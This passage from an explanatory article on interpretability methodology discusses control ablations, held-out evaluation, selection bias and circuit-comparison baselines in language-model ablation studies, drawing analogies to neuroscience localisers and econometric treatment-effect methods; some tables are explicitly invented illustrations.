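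### Control ablations and matched tokens

Even a large held-out average does not show that this particular component is responsible for the difference between the category and other text. Repeated names might be easily disrupted by any ablation. Three controls address this, shown here with invented figures in nats:

| Ablation | Repeated names | Matched tokens | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
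| The head | 0.080 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| A comparable head | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| A random direction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A comparable head is one from the same layer with an output of similar size. If ablating it also raised the loss on repeated names by 0.08 nats, the result would be more informative about repeated names than about the head under study. A single comparison is rarely enough, because the effects of ablating random heads can vary widely, as Xu found. Researchers should ablate many such heads and report the spread of the effects.

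Removing a random direction from the vector shows how much damage comes from disturbing the model at all. Here it raises the loss on tokens outside the category by an average of 0.001 nats per token, as much as ablating the head does. The 980 nats of total loss that ablating the head adds on these tokens may therefore come from general disruption and not from the loss of a second function.

Matched tokens are tokens outside the category that resemble its members in other ways, such as capitalised words of similar frequency. They should also have a similar loss in the intact model, because saturation hides effects on easily predicted tokens. If ablating the head had the same average effect on repeated names and matched tokens, the head might help with uncertain predictions or rare words in general, rather than with repeated names specifically.

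### Position information in GPT-2

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports an ablation with two of these controls. The researchers predicted each attention head's output in GPT-2 Small from its average behaviour towards each type of token, then ranked the 144 heads by how much their real output differed from the prediction. Five of the top seven carry information about a token's position in the text. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers found 20 directions in which these heads write it and removed them from the heads' outputs.

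Removing the 20 directions raised the loss by an average of 0.0117 nats. Removing the same directions from layer-1 heads that do not write in them raised it by 0.0003, and removing 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011. These controls show that the act of removing directions has little effect on the loss.

The two controls are weaker evidence that position information is special, because both removed less of the heads' output than the main ablation did. The chosen directions held 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined output. That output has 768 dimensions, so 20 random directions would hold about 2.6% of the variance on average. A stricter control would remove random directions until it had removed as much of the output as the main ablation did.

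The researchers then sorted the effects by the type of token the model had to predict. The average effect was largest inside numbers and slightly negative on word continuations. These types depend only on the form of the target token, so the ablation could not influence which tokens belonged to each. The researchers did not report fixing the types in advance or using separate text for the breakdown. With only four broad types, they had little room to choose favourable ones. However, they concluded that the heads support moving forward through a sequence rather than joining word pieces using the same results that gave them the idea.

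The breakdown also omits each type's share of the total effect, which depends on how common the type is. Suppose that 2% of the tokens are inside numbers, 73% begin a word, 12% are punctuation and 13% continue a word. These proportions are invented, but they reproduce the overall average of 0.0117. Numbers would then account for about 5% of the total effect and word beginnings for nearly all of it, although the average is higher on numbers. The researchers did not report the control ablations by type either, which would show whether numbers are sensitive to any disturbance.

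The study also found that one head's average output on month names departed unusually far from the prediction (p = 0.00014), but the difference was negligible when the researchers looked at individual occurrences of month names (p = 0.75). They described some heads by reading the eight tokens, out of 600,000, on which each head's output departed furthest from its prediction. For one head, all eight outputs pointed to the topic of the document. This suggests a good hypothesis about the head, but the only evidence for it so far comes from the search that picked those tokens.

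### Circuits for rare and common tokens

Researchers who look for circuits face the same problem. A circuit is a set of components and connections that preserves a model's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated. Researchers who find different circuits for different inputs may conclude that the model processes those inputs differently.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion by varying token frequency while keeping the task the same. The model read five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to predict the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a sequence came from a single frequency band, and each band had the same mix of word lengths. In a fifth, the researchers drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They searched for a circuit three times per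 condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They used 1,050 sequences to find each circuit and 225 others to test it. Every circuit did better than 100 random circuits of the same size.

The circuits differed by band. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Overlap was 0.013 to 0.032 higher within a band than between bands. Some connections appeared in only one band's circuits, so they looked specialised for rare or common words.

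To test this, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The average gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where they had found the connections, so connections that seemed to be for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. If they had tested each set only on its own band, they would have seen a large gain but no sign that it extended to the other bands.

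The connections kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. It shrank to at most 1.2 points when the researchers used zero ablation instead of resampling, although zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near chance. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the text.

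Accuracy also depended on the level at which a circuit was evaluated. A lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, while a strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test, enough to hide most differences between circuits.

### Ties and baselines

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found an even larger dependence on how researchers compare circuits. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed logical rules, so they knew which rules each proof needed, and they included random names and irrelevant premises.

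They then compared circuits from an ordinary model and from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. On cases that both models solved, the two lists had an overlap of 0.666, which suggests that the models share much of their circuitry. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by listing order, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the same circuits and scores gave an overlap of 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against a random baseline of 0.155.

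Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and how a random baseline performs. In a study of token categories, the rule's coverage is the random baseline for the rule's share of the total effect.

Sheng and Fu also ran an ablation with closely matched tasks. Some proofs combined two rules, and their circuits contained components found in neither of the single-rule circuits. In the sparse model, ablating those components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The single-rule proofs use the same notation and logical steps, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop. Ablating these components was not consistently more damaging than ablating others. When Sheng and Fu compared matched subsets of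 equal size from inside and outside the group, the result varied by task.

### Neurons for the last digit of a sum

Measuring on separate data matters more in some studies than in others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to the last digit of a sum. They gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each neuron, they calculated an attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much the neuron contributes to the model's scores for the most likely answers. They kept the neurons whose attribution best separated sums with a given last digit from other sums, and reported the average attribution for each group. For one neuron, the averages were 3.67% for sums ending in 2 and 0.00% for all others.

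These figures are not ablation effects, and the researchers describe no separate data for them. They appear to have selected the neurons and calculated the averages on the same 10,000 sums, so the selection partly guaranteed a large difference between the two averages.

Chance is nevertheless unlikely to explain the strongest results. The researchers measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen sum in the class has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen sum outside it. A neuron unrelated to the last digit would score about 0.5. With 1,000 sums in the class and 9,000 outside, chance would usually move that score by no more than 0.02 if the sums were independent. The neuron for sums ending in 2 scored 0.998. The 10,000 sums are also all the additions of this kind, so the result does not have to generalize to a wider population.

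The researchers also repeated the search for properties that they did not expect the model to track, such as the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, 7 or 9. The scores for these remainders stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This is a good control for the search because it shows what the same selection finds when there is probably nothing to find. Selection is a greater risk in their study of antonyms in nine languages, where each language had only six prompts.

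For their main test, on subject-verb agreement, they did separate the data, finding circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluating them on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly on the new sentences.

### Localiser scans in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had an established way to avoid double dipping before the disputes of 2009. With a functional localiser, they use one scan to find a region and another to measure its response. For example, they might show a person faces and houses in the first scan to find the voxels that respond more to faces. In the main experiment, they measure whether attention changes the response of those voxels.

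Karl Friston and colleagues criticised this practice in *A Critique of Functional Localisers* (2006). They argued that a localiser often amounts to conditions taken out of a larger experiment. In the example, researchers could show faces and houses, with and without attention, in one experiment. They could then use the same data to find the face region and test the effect of attention, as long as the two comparisons are independent. They could also see whether attention affects faces and houses differently. Restricting the analysis to a region chosen beforehand could hide effects elsewhere, and averaging over the region could hide differences within it.

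In *Divide and Conquer* (2006), Rebecca Saxe, Matthew Brett and Nancy Kanwisher defended localisers, which are separate scans used to find a functional region in each person. The region's location varies slightly between people, so a localiser lets researchers compare the same region across people. It also reduces the number of places they test, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

Ablation researchers can follow both sides' advice. They can write the rule on the search part, as with a localiser, and then measure every held-out token, not just the selected ones. Measuring tokens outside the category takes no extra computation, because the model has to process the whole text anyway. Crossing the rule with a second label, such as the language of the document, corresponds to the larger experiment that Friston and colleagues recommended.

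### Sorting tokens by predicted effect

Sometimes the search suggests no simple rule. Economists face a similar problem when they want to know which people benefit most from a programme. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018), Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues proposed training a model on one part of the data to predict each person's benefit. Researchers then sort the people in the other part into groups by predicted benefit and measure each group's average benefit.

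For an ablation study, the predictor would estimate a token's ablation effect from the text alone. The following invented results sort a million held-out tokens into fifths:

| Group by predicted effect | Predicted average (nats) | Measured average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 0.020 | 0.0100 |
| Second | 0.006 | 0.0018 |
| Third | 0.003 | 0.0007 |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Lowest fifth | −0.002 | 0.0001 |

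The predictor exaggerates the differences because it has partly learned chance patterns in the search text. The measured averages do not have this bias, and by that measure the highest fifth accounts for 78% of the total effect. For the component with random effects, the predictions might vary just as much, but all five measured averages would be within about 0.0004 nats of zero.

Measurement is simpler in an ablation study than in economics, because the study has the loss on every token both with and without the component. In economics, a person either takes part in a programme or doesn't, so nobody observes the benefit for that person directly.

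The researcher still has to describe such a group before using it to support a claim about a kind of text. Chernozhukov and colleagues compare the characteristics of the most and least affected groups. In an ablation study, the researcher might find that repeated names make up 9% of the tokens in the highest fifth and almost none of those in the lowest.

Results can also depend on how the data happened to be divided, so they repeat the division many times and report the median estimate. To allow for the extra uncertainty, they take the median limits of 97.5% intervals and claim only 95% confidence.

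### What the procedure costs

A simple rule may miss tokens on which the component has the same function. Suppose that the head in the example also helps when a name returns after a different word, as when a text mentions "Dr. Seuss" and later "Theodor Seuss". If the held-out part contains 10,000 such tokens, also with an average effect of 0.08 nats, they account for 800 of the 980 nats listed under other tokens in the table. A rule that included them would cover 3% of the text and account for 93% of the total effect instead of 62%. The original average of 0.08 is still correct, but the 62% share understates how specialised the head is.

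If the researcher widens the rule after finding this gap in the held-out results, the wider rule is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on new text.

Dividing the text also leaves fewer examples of rare tokens. Suppose a category has 200 tokens in the whole collection, with an average effect of 0.08 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the tokens are independent, the standard error is 0.035 with all 200 and 0.05 with the 100 in a held-out half, so the average is 2.3 standard errors above zero in the whole collection but only 1.6 in the half. Researchers can leave more tokens for the test by searching a smaller part of the text, or they can swap the roles of the two halves and combine the results. But each half may suggest a different rule, and the combined average would then not describe a single category.

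Trying many rules on the held-out text brings back the selection bias that the division was meant to prevent. If 100 unrelated rules each select 100 tokens with a true average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the highest measured average will be about 0.125 nats, which is larger than the real effect in the previous example. With 20,000 tokens per rule and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, it would be only 0.0018 nats. The problem is therefore most serious for rare categories, which are also hurt most by dividing the text.

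Researchers who expect to compare several rules can divide the text into three parts. They form rules on the first, choose between them on the second, and use the third once to measure the rule they chose. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their circuits, setting the threshold for removing connections on one set of sequences and reporting accuracy on another. Researchers studying common categories in a small model can easily get more text and lose little if a rule fails, but a language with few surviving documents may have enough text for only one test.
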